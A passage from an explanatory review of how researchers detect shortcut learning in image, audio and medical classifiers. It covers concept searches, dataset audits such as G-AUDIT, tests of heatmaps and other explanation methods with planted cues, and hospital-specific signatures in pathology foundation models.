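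2. For each misclassified image, it changes the internal response in the direction that reduces the error, leaving the model unchanged.
3. It records which concepts appear or disappear. A concept's score is the average of two net rates: how often it appears when the method corrects a missed case, and how often it disappears when the method corrects a false alarm.

A concept that appears in 70% of the missed cases and disappears in 60% of the false alarms scores 0.65. The researchers treat anything above 0.55 as a suspected shortcut.

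To test the suspected shortcuts, they removed those concepts from the model's responses without retraining it. On Waterbirds, a standard set of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut being tested was sex, accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave an average of 45.4%, but the results varied so much that the comparison is weak.

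For CelebA, the suspected concepts seemed to represent hair length and shape and were only weakly related to the recorded sex, so the method may have found a cue that the dataset does not label. But a person still has to look at the patches and decide what a concept represents.

The method also needs images with correct class labels, and the model must misclassify enough of them. If a cue agrees with the label in every available image, it causes no mistakes, so the search cannot find it. So far, the researchers have tried the method only on benchmarks with known cues. In two of these, the cue was planted. In CelebA, the link between hair colour and sex is natural, but they strengthened it by selecting images.

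### Mapping a suspected attribute

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) describes a search that starts with a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and maps where in the image a model may be using it. The search compares heatmaps from three models: the model under examination, a model that predicts the suspected attribute, and a reference model trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute.

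The method divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It then removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain from the rankings of the examined model and the attribute model. If what remains is similar, the two models share a pattern that the task does not account for. The squares responsible for the similarity form a shortcut map for that image. Clustering these maps, together with similar maps for the task itself, shows whether the suspected shortcut takes different forms in different images.

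The researchers applied this method to two types of network and five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and the tissue images in Camelyon17. They found several patterns within a dataset, which a single average map would have hidden. The groups also had different error rates, so an examiner could find many of a model's mistakes by checking the riskiest groups first.

Most of the images were ordinary photographs or medical images without planted marks, but the researchers knew the attribute in every case. A user must name the attribute, have it recorded for enough images and train two extra models. The maps also need careful reading, because a square can count towards the shortcut when its importance is lower than expected in both heatmaps, as well as when it is higher in both.

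### Descriptions in words

A sound classifier may learn to recognise applause by the laughter that often comes with it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested whether language models could find and name such cues. Their procedure silences short segments of a recording to measure how much each one affects the classifier's answer, and keeps the most important tenth. Six models that process sound and text describe these segments. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts per class, and a concept is kept if at least three of the six models support it.

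The researchers used real recordings in which two sounds occurred together. They chose the training clips so that the second sound accompanied every example of the target class and was absent from clean versions of the data. To check whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they measured its *recall* with and without the second sound. Recall here means the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier labeled correctly.

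| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the procedure named it clearly in three cases. For wind, it gave only a vague description, so someone would have to listen to the recordings to identify the sound. The dog classifier did not depend on the clock, and the procedure correctly did not flag it. None of the five accompanying sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained on clean data.

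A user who didn't know the answers would have found these lists harder to interpret. For the clean applause classifier, the concepts included "Explosion", apparently a misidentified burst of clapping, and "Beep", probably from music that the procedure had cut off abruptly. Half of the 30 applause clips were labelled as containing music, so "Beep" could point to another shortcut, but the researchers did not test this. Users of the procedure don't need to suspect a cue in advance, but someone still has to decide which concepts belong to the task and check the others by experiment.

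### Auditing the dataset instead

All these searches need a trained model. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that made the news in the summer of 2026, checks the data before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describes the tool. For every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, G-AUDIT estimates *utility*, which is how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer, and *detectability*, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image, text or medical record. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

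The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of separating malignant from benign conditions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

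Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict the diagnosis in this collection. Age was informative but hard to detect. Year and image size ranked high on both measures, probably because they reflect the clinic or camera. The original size was still detectable after the researchers had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions. They estimate, from experiments with an artificial attribute of similar utility, that a model relying on year or image size could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case.

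They also audited 5,201 passages from health records, labelled for whether doctors had used stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex. A model that recognises the specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, because one specialty had only female patients and another had about 95% Black patients. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing.

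These attributes all occurred naturally. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), also reliably identified planted marks that were almost invisible. But the audit only identifies cues a model could use, and doesn't show whether the model relies on them.

Like matching, the audit covers only recorded attributes. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gave The Jerusalem Post (*New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*) the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often contain rulers for measuring tumours. Rulers were not among the attributes audited in the skin collection, so G-AUDIT could have flagged them only indirectly, for instance through image size. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would detect cues such as chest drains automatically, but for the NIH X-rays a radiologist would first have had to label the drains.

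## Tests of explanation methods with planted cues

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers need to know what the model relies on. For the pneumonia and hip fracture models, they had to infer this from other experiments. With a planted cue, they know what they inserted and can measure how strongly the model responds to it.

Adebayo and colleagues used planted cues to test whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They chose three tasks: estimating a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they linked one class to a cue. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. The other two cues were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

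The team added the cue to images from other classes to check which models had learned it. The *spurious score* was the share of these images whose predicted class then changed to the linked class. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

### How the methods work

Four of the methods produce heatmaps:

- *Input gradients* measure how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly.
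- *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the image, calculates the gradients, and averages the results over 50 noisy copies. The heatmap looks less speckled as a result.
- *Integrated gradients* work like Expected Gradients in the COVID-19 study, but follow a single path to the image, starting from a blank one.
- *Guided backpropagation* calculates gradients layer by layer, from the output back to the image, but discards negative values along the way.

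The formula for integrated gradients, where *x* is the image, *b* the blank baseline and *f* the model's output for one class, is:

*score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα*

Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At full brightness the ordinary gradient is 0, which suggests the pixel is irrelevant. Along the path from black, however, the slope is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying this average by the total change in brightness, also 1, gives a score of 1, which is the pixel's whole contribution. The score depends on the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues used black, so a black pixel always scores zero, and the method can't highlight an empty black corner where a tag is missing.

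*Concept activation vectors* produce the concept scores introduced at the start. The version in this study, TCAV, works as follows:

1. A person collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that do not.
2. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's internal features. Its weights define a direction that runs from "no tag" towards "tag".
3. For images of a given class, the method calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for the class.

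For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions doctors use to judge growth, such as the finger joints and the wrist. These regions became the ordinary concepts, and the planted cues were extra concepts.

*Influence functions* rank training images. They estimate how the model's error on a test image would change if one training image had counted slightly more during training:

*influence = −(gradient of the test error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training error)*

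The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training error curves around the final model. A negative result means the training image helped. The calculation is slow and often inaccurate for deep networks, so the team applied it to simpler models trained to imitate them.

### What the heatmaps revealed

The team compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They asked three questions:

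- *Known cue:* when the image contains the cue, how similar is the faulty model's heatmap to an ideal one that highlights only the cue? High values are good.
- *Cause for concern:* when the image does not contain the cue, how similar are the heatmaps of the faulty model and a normal one? High values are bad, because a viewer would have nothing unusual to notice.
- *False alarm:* when the image contains the cue, how similar are the heatmaps of the normal and faulty models? High values are bad, because the normal model would look faulty too.

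The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: known cue | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known cue | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

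The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. Across the three tasks, the known-cue values ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The blur values are uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The researchers do not explain the difference.

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. The team compared normal models' heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a faulty model, which highlights only the tag, and found similarities between 0.41 and 0.81. For dog photographs, normal models scored about the same as faulty ones (0.73 to 0.81 against 0.71 to 0.88), so a viewer who saw a highlighted tag could not tell which kind of model had produced the heatmap.

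Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, because a tag can shift a normal model's output slightly without changing its answer, and the spurious score counts only changed answers. But a heatmap that gives a trivial influence the same prominence as a decisive one is still misleading. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had earlier found that some heatmap methods tend to overstate how much a feature matters to the model.

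### A puzzle in the cause-for-concern values

The researchers conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue, but their own measure gives only limited support for this. For the tag, every method except guided backpropagation had cause-for-concern values between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly what the team calls weak similarity. The faulty and normal models' heatmaps therefore looked quite different on images without a tag, so by the logic of the measure, a viewer should have had some chance of noticing a problem.

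The team points out that the false-alarm values are usually higher than the cause-for-concern values. Because both measures rise as a method gets worse, this suggests only that false alarms are the bigger problem. It does not show that the heatmaps fail to respond to an unknown cue.

Their conclusion may still be right, because a difference between two heatmaps need not come from the cue. Two normal models that started from different random numbers could also produce different heatmaps, and the published tables do not show how similar those would be. Someone inspecting a finished model also usually has no normal version to compare it with, so they have to decide from one set of heatmaps whether it looks wrong.

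Guided backpropagation had the highest cause-for-concern values, 0.64 to 0.75, but its heatmaps are a poor guide to what any model has learned. They hardly changed when the same group randomized the weights in the upper layers of a trained network in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020).

### Concepts and influential training images

When the researchers tested for the planted cues directly, concept scores responded to the tag and the stripes but not to the blur. The scores were also less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. Among the ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, the researchers found no significant difference between faulty and normal models. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because they tested only a handful of concepts, but a user who saw only those scores would have had no warning of the fault.

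The team also tried ACE, a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions did better with the blur. When a test image contained any of the three cues, more of its top-ranked training images also contained that cue if the model was faulty. A user would still have to choose a test image with the cue and then notice what the training images had in common. A popular quality check measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. This share increased in faulty models, so a user who relied on the check would trust a faulty model more.

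### What 200 people decided

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups learned about possible spurious cues beforehand. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

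| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, and they did so only when warned, with a median rating of 2. This is the study's best evidence that existing methods fail when the cue is unknown, because it measures what people do with explanations and does not depend on a similarity score.

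However, the explanations did lower people's ratings of the faulty model. Those who had received no warning gave it a 4 when they saw only predictions and a 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation, and all three differences were statistically significant. With influential training images, the drop reflected general caution, since the normal model also got a 3. With heatmaps and concept scores, people rated the normal model one point higher than the faulty one, so they noticed something, but not enough to reject the faulty model. This might help a hospital, but only if it investigated every model with a lukewarm rating instead of installing any model that nobody had rejected.

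Heatmaps did somewhat better in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which involved 54 people and used the whole background as the planted cue. In one experiment, the researchers put all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of bamboo. The resulting model classified pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo with 97% accuracy. Most of the heatmap methods highlighted the background.

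The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, with or without a background cue, and saw one of three kinds of heatmap.

| Heatmap method | Normal model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants said that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Opinions still varied widely, and some people recommended the model. Participants were more decisive about models with other defects, such as wrong labels in the training data, but they relied mainly on those models' visibly wrong predictions. A model that uses a shortcut makes few such errors as long as the test images contain the cue.

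A background that fills most of the picture is probably easier to notice than a small tag, because anyone can see that the heatmap doesn't highlight the dog. The two studies also differed in other ways, including who took part, so this explanation is only a guess.

### A classifier in place of the viewer

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to the 2022 study by replacing the human viewer with a second neural network. If that network can tell faulty models from clean ones by their explanations, the explanations contain information about the cue, whether or not people can see it.

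They used two collections of simple computer-generated images. One, dSprites, contains flat shapes, and the other, 3dshapes, contains coloured objects in a room. The planted cues were a small square, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not.
2. They produced explanations from 70 models of each kind.
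3. They trained a classifier to judge from a single explanation whether the model behind it was faulty.
4. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The table shows how often the classifier was right, where guessing would give 50%.

| Images and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
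| dSprites, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| dSprites, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify the faulty models from their heatmaps. It was right at least 98% of the time even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. A person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing obviously wrong.

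These results refute the claim that heatmaps contain no trace of an unknown cue, but they don't show that anyone could use the trace to find one. The cue was unknown only in that nobody described it to the classifier, which had been trained on heatmaps from 70 models with exactly that cue and 70 without it. Anyone who can train 70 faulty models for this purpose must already know the cue. The researchers trained and tested each classifier on a single cue, so we don't know whether a classifier trained on squares and stripes would recognise a model that relies on noise. Testing this would come much closer to the problem of an unknown cue.

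The near-perfect scores on unrelated images also make it unclear whether the classifier detected the models' use of the cue. The faulty and clean models were trained on different data, which could leave general differences between them. The classifier may have used those differences to identify which dataset a model was trained on.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure in the 2022 study. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the stripe (or its usual place) for a faulty model and the object itself for a clean one. These heatmaps should differ as much as possible, but their cause-for-concern value was 0.991, compared with 0.996 for heatmaps of pure noise. If the measure can't separate a perfect method from a useless one, its values are weak evidence of what a viewer would notice.

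The criticism applies less directly to the original figures, though. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two images of random noise, so the two teams must have calculated or scaled the measure differently. A value of 0.37 from one paper therefore can't be compared with 0.99 from the other.

### Making sure that the model needs the cue

All these tests assume that the experimenters know what a correct explanation looks like. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) question this assumption for the pictures of birds and dogs. They found that a model trained on them can do well using the background alone, the animal alone, or both. A heatmap that highlights part of the bird may therefore be correct, even if a test counts it as an error.

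The same objection applies in part to the hospital tag. A spurious score above 0.85 means that adding the tag usually changes the model's answer, but the model may still use the bones when a real pre-puberty X-ray has a tag. The ideal heatmap assigns everything to the tag, so some of the gap between the known-cue values and 1 could reflect the model's use of the bones.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by making the cue the only feature that predicted the label. They collected photographs of similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so the birds' appearance was no longer predictive. They then altered only the photographs labelled positive, adding a watermark, blur or noise, or changing the brightness or colour. A model that scores well on new photographs made in this way must be using the alteration.

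The researchers trained 100 models, 70% of which were over 95% accurate, and measured what share of each heatmap's score fell inside the altered area. A correct heatmap should put nearly all of its score there. They tested input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM is related to the class activation maps used in the pneumonia study. LIME hides different parts of the image and fits a simple formula to the changes in the model's output. SHAP also hides parts of the image, and averages each part's effect over many combinations of the others.

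None of the methods was reliable. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the score in the right area. Random scores would have averaged 40%, because that area covered an average of 40% of the image. SHAP's success also depended heavily on the type of alteration. Making the alteration more visible helped SHAP with watermarks but otherwise had no consistent effect.

A similar test used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative, and nothing else predicted the label. The model had an *attention* mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a summary, and people often read these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, although the model could not have succeeded without them.

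Random labels make the test clean but unrealistic, because real models combine shortcuts with genuine signs of the answer. When the researchers varied how well the birds' appearance predicted the label, most heatmaps did not track the change in a sensible way. They recommend that before inspecting a real model, people train a similar model that has to use a known cue and check whether the chosen method highlights it. Passing this check shows only that a method can find that kind of cue, but a method that fails is unlikely to find anything subtler.

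### Cues missing from the image

A heatmap explains one image, and that image may not contain the cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a model on photographs of sheep and cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep photographs. The model learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when the square was missing. For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted mainly the sheep, which looks reasonable but doesn't reveal the cause of the mistake.

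Their alternative, *training feature attribution*, looks for the cause in the training images:

1. For the test image and each training image, it calculates the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction in which training on that image would change the model's internal numbers.
2. It compares the directions using the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means that training on one image would also reduce the error on the other, and a negative value means that it would increase it.
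3. For the training images with the strongest effect, it calculates how much each pixel contributes to the cosine. The result is a heatmap of the training image.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. Anyone who looked through the training photographs of sheep would have seen the squares but not known that the model used them. Influence functions worked less well in these experiments because they often selected unusual or mislabelled images that had little to do with the test image.

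The numerical evidence comes from test images that contained the cue. Bacha and George trained small networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the patch became more common, the training heatmaps concentrated more on it. The test images were ships to which the researchers had added the patch, so an ordinary heatmap might have revealed it too. For cues missing from the test image, the evidence is mainly the sheep example. The method also requires the training images, which a hospital or company that receives a finished model often doesn't have.

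A heatmap can sometimes reveal a cue that is missing from the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on pictures of cars and cats in which every car picture had a small white marker in the top left corner. On test pictures without the marker, the Grad-CAM heatmap still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, and a simple gradient heatmap did so 56% of the time.

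A model can treat the absence of a cue as evidence. If every car image has a marker in one corner and no cat image does, an empty corner suggests a cat, and a correct heatmap should highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues found that heatmaps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. They suggest that the model detects the watermark when it is there and otherwise defaults to the negative answer, so no particular place in the image accounts for that answer. Methods that hide parts of an image have a further difficulty, because they can cover a watermark but can't easily create one.

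A highlighted empty corner is a useful warning, because nothing there could identify a car or a cat. The highlight shows which part of the image the model uses, but the viewer would need an image with the marker to learn what the model responds to there.

### Newer tests

Tests that combine many explanations have had more encouraging results than tests in which people view a few at a time. In the experiments with watermarked zebras, Hinns and Martens found that their summaries of many heatmaps also revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images, including some that hardly affected accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues did not test such summaries, SpRAy clustering, or counterfactual images, so their negative results do not extend to these methods.

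In sound experiments by Bolaños and colleagues, the procedure named most of the learned shortcuts, which also partly disagrees with the 2022 study. The results depended heavily on which models described the sound segments. The best of the six found every expected concept alone, while two of them contributed only 9 of the 22 concepts that the group as a whole accepted. The task was easier than in the 2022 study because the recordings contained the shortcut and the researchers who judged whether the list included it knew the right answer.

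Planted cues are often simpler than those in real hospital data. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested heatmaps without planting any cues. They trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays: a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. They tested both on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and site.

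The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, adjusting for the size of the chest in the image. If a sensible-looking heatmap indicates a sound decision, this measure should separate correct findings from wrong ones. They compared it with the model's confidence, the distance between its output and the decision threshold. The table gives the AUC for telling the DenseNet's correct positive findings from its wrong ones.

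| Test images | Heatmap's focus on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps were no better than chance at NIH and Stanford, and less informative than confidence in Hanoi. The researchers also built an error detector at NIH that used confidence and a second check of the model's consistency. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011 at any site, and made it worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi. At NIH, other things being equal, heatmaps more focused on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany wrong findings, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct ones.

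This experiment measures errors, not reliance on shortcuts. A model can use the lungs and still be wrong, and it can use a shortcut that lies inside them, so a heatmap might reveal a shortcut and still fail to predict which answers are wrong. But the result counts against a common practice, in which a doctor sees a heatmap beside each prediction and trusts the predictions whose heatmaps highlight the chest. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most focused heatmaps would have reduced that share to 50%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence would have reduced it to 42%. At NIH, selecting by heatmap focus would have raised the share slightly, from 64% to 65%.

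## Pretrained medical models that recognise the hospital

The medical classifiers described so far each had one task. A *pretrained model*, also called a foundation model, learns once from a large collection of images, and other developers then build many tools on it. If the model has learned to separate images by hospital, that information reaches all of those tools, including those whose developers have never seen the original training data.

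Much of the evidence comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. Laboratories stain the slices with two dyes and scan them, but they differ in how thickly they cut, how long they stain and which scanner they use, so each laboratory's images have distinctive features.

### From a slide to a list of numbers

Developers typically use a pretrained pathology model in three steps:

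1. A program divides the scanned slide into small square patches, often 256 by 256 pixels.
2. The pretrained model converts each patch into a list of numbers of fixed length, called an *embedding*. UNI, a widely used model, produces 1,024 numbers per patch.
3. The developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings of patches with known diagnoses. The pretrained model itself stays unchanged.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number *z* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

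*score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b*

Suppose *z₁* rises with the number of tumour cells and *z₂* with the darkness of one hospital's stain. The embedding then *encodes* the hospital, but the classifier *uses* that information only if *w₂* is not zero. Training will move *w₂* away from zero if the hospital helps predict the diagnosis in the developer's own data. In real embeddings, however, each number usually mixes several properties.

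Most of these pretrained models learn without diagnostic labels. One common method makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to give them similar embeddings, and to give different images different embeddings. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that such training captures any differences in the data, including technical ones.

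### Tissue slides that reveal their source

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour samples from many hospitals. They trained ordinary networks to identify the contributing site from histology images for six types of cancer. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, so sites were about as easy to recognise as they are from chest X-rays. A network given only clinical facts, such as the patient's age and the tumour's stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the patients explain little of the result.

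The usual remedy is *stain normalisation*, which adjusts the colours of every image to a common standard. Site prediction still had an AUC above 0.85 with every version the team tried. Normalisation changed the colours but did little to the fine texture, which also differed between sites.

The team then measured how much the signatures inflate test scores. They trained models to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, including mutations, stage and survival, and tested each model in two ways. Both methods divide the slides into three groups, and each group takes a turn as the test set while the model trains on the other two. In the ordinary version, slides from one site can be in all three groups. In *preserved-site cross-validation*, all the slides from a site are in the same group, so the model is never tested on slides from a site it trained on.

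Keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had predicted in the ordinary test. The AUC for predicting the ancestry of breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The AUC for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, hardly changed.

This can affect patients at a hospital like the University of Chicago, the only site whose breast cancer samples came mostly from patients of African ancestry. Models trained with the ordinary split, which included other Chicago slides in the training data, were more likely to wrongly assign African ancestry to patients there. This comparison involved only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

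A score can fall even if the model had not used a site's signature. Some mutations were rare enough for this to happen by chance, and the split can hide a real biological association that exists at only one site. But the method agrees with external tests where they exist. BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability in colon cancer remained detectable, and earlier models for both had worked on external data.

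Embeddings also contain the hospital's signature, even when they come from a network with no medical training. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Embeddings from a network trained on everyday pictures predicted the site with 70% accuracy, compared with over 86% for a network of the same design trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides.

### Neighbours by disease or by hospital

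An embedding can be treated as a point in space, so that similar images lie close together. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether a patch's nearest neighbours share its disease or its hospital. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and compared ten publicly available pathology models. For each patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a *robustness index*:

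*robustness index = number of neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ number of neighbours from the same medical centre*

Both counts are totals over all the patches, and a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts towards each. If an average of 30 neighbours per patch share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. The table gives the index for six of the models, and the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on their embeddings.

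| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type | Medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, but a classifier could still identify the centre from its embeddings about as well as from UNI's. The index measures which kind of information dominates the distances between images, and a hospital signature can be easy to detect without dominating those distances.

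The index is also a poor measure of how useful a model is. In this dataset, two patches chosen at random have the same cancer type 21% of the time and come from the same centre 21% of the time. An embedding with no information would therefore score about 1.0, better than nine of the ten models.

To see whether the hospital signature caused mistakes, de Jong and colleagues examined a classifier that gives each patch the most common diagnosis among its neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so 20% of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, the share was over 95% among the closest neighbours. A classifier that learns weights could in principle ignore the hospital, but one such classifier was also more likely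 to misclassify the patches that the neighbour method got wrong in this way.

### Encoding a cue and using it

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied how classifiers come to use the hospital information encoded in embeddings. They took lymph node patches from two Dutch hospitals, in Nijmegen (Radboud) and Utrecht, and trained simple classifiers to detect cancer from the embeddings of nine pretrained models. The hospital could be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings.

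The team changed only the mix of training patches. In the first mix, half of each hospital's patches showed cancer. In the next three, the share rose to 67%, 83% and 100% at Radboud and fell to 33%, 17% and 0% at Utrecht. The fixed test set had the opposite pattern, with healthy tissue from Radboud and cancer from Utrecht. A classifier that used only the hospital would get every test patch wrong.

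Accuracy was over 90% with the balanced mix. It had already dropped significantly with the 83% mix, and with the most unbalanced mix it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the drop depended on the later training data. The most unbalanced mix is an extreme case, because hospital and diagnosis match perfectly and nothing in the training data favours learning one over the other. But a developer who collects cancer slides from a specialist centre and healthy ones from elsewhere would create this situation.

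BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of these researchers work, describes a later example of such an error. A classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

In ordinary training data the link is weaker, but it can still affect predictions. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, built classifiers on eight pretrained models to predict the outcome of colorectal cancer. They tested the classifiers on 2,875 patients with two tissue sections each. A British laboratory had prepared and scanned one section, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five machines. They compared the predictions for each patient across all these images.

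Classifiers built on Hibou-L put the same patient in the same risk group only about 75% of the time. The figure was 82% for Phikon-v2 and between 85% and 91% for the other six models. Some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between the two sections, but those differences can't explain why predictions changed when a different machine scanned the same glass slide.

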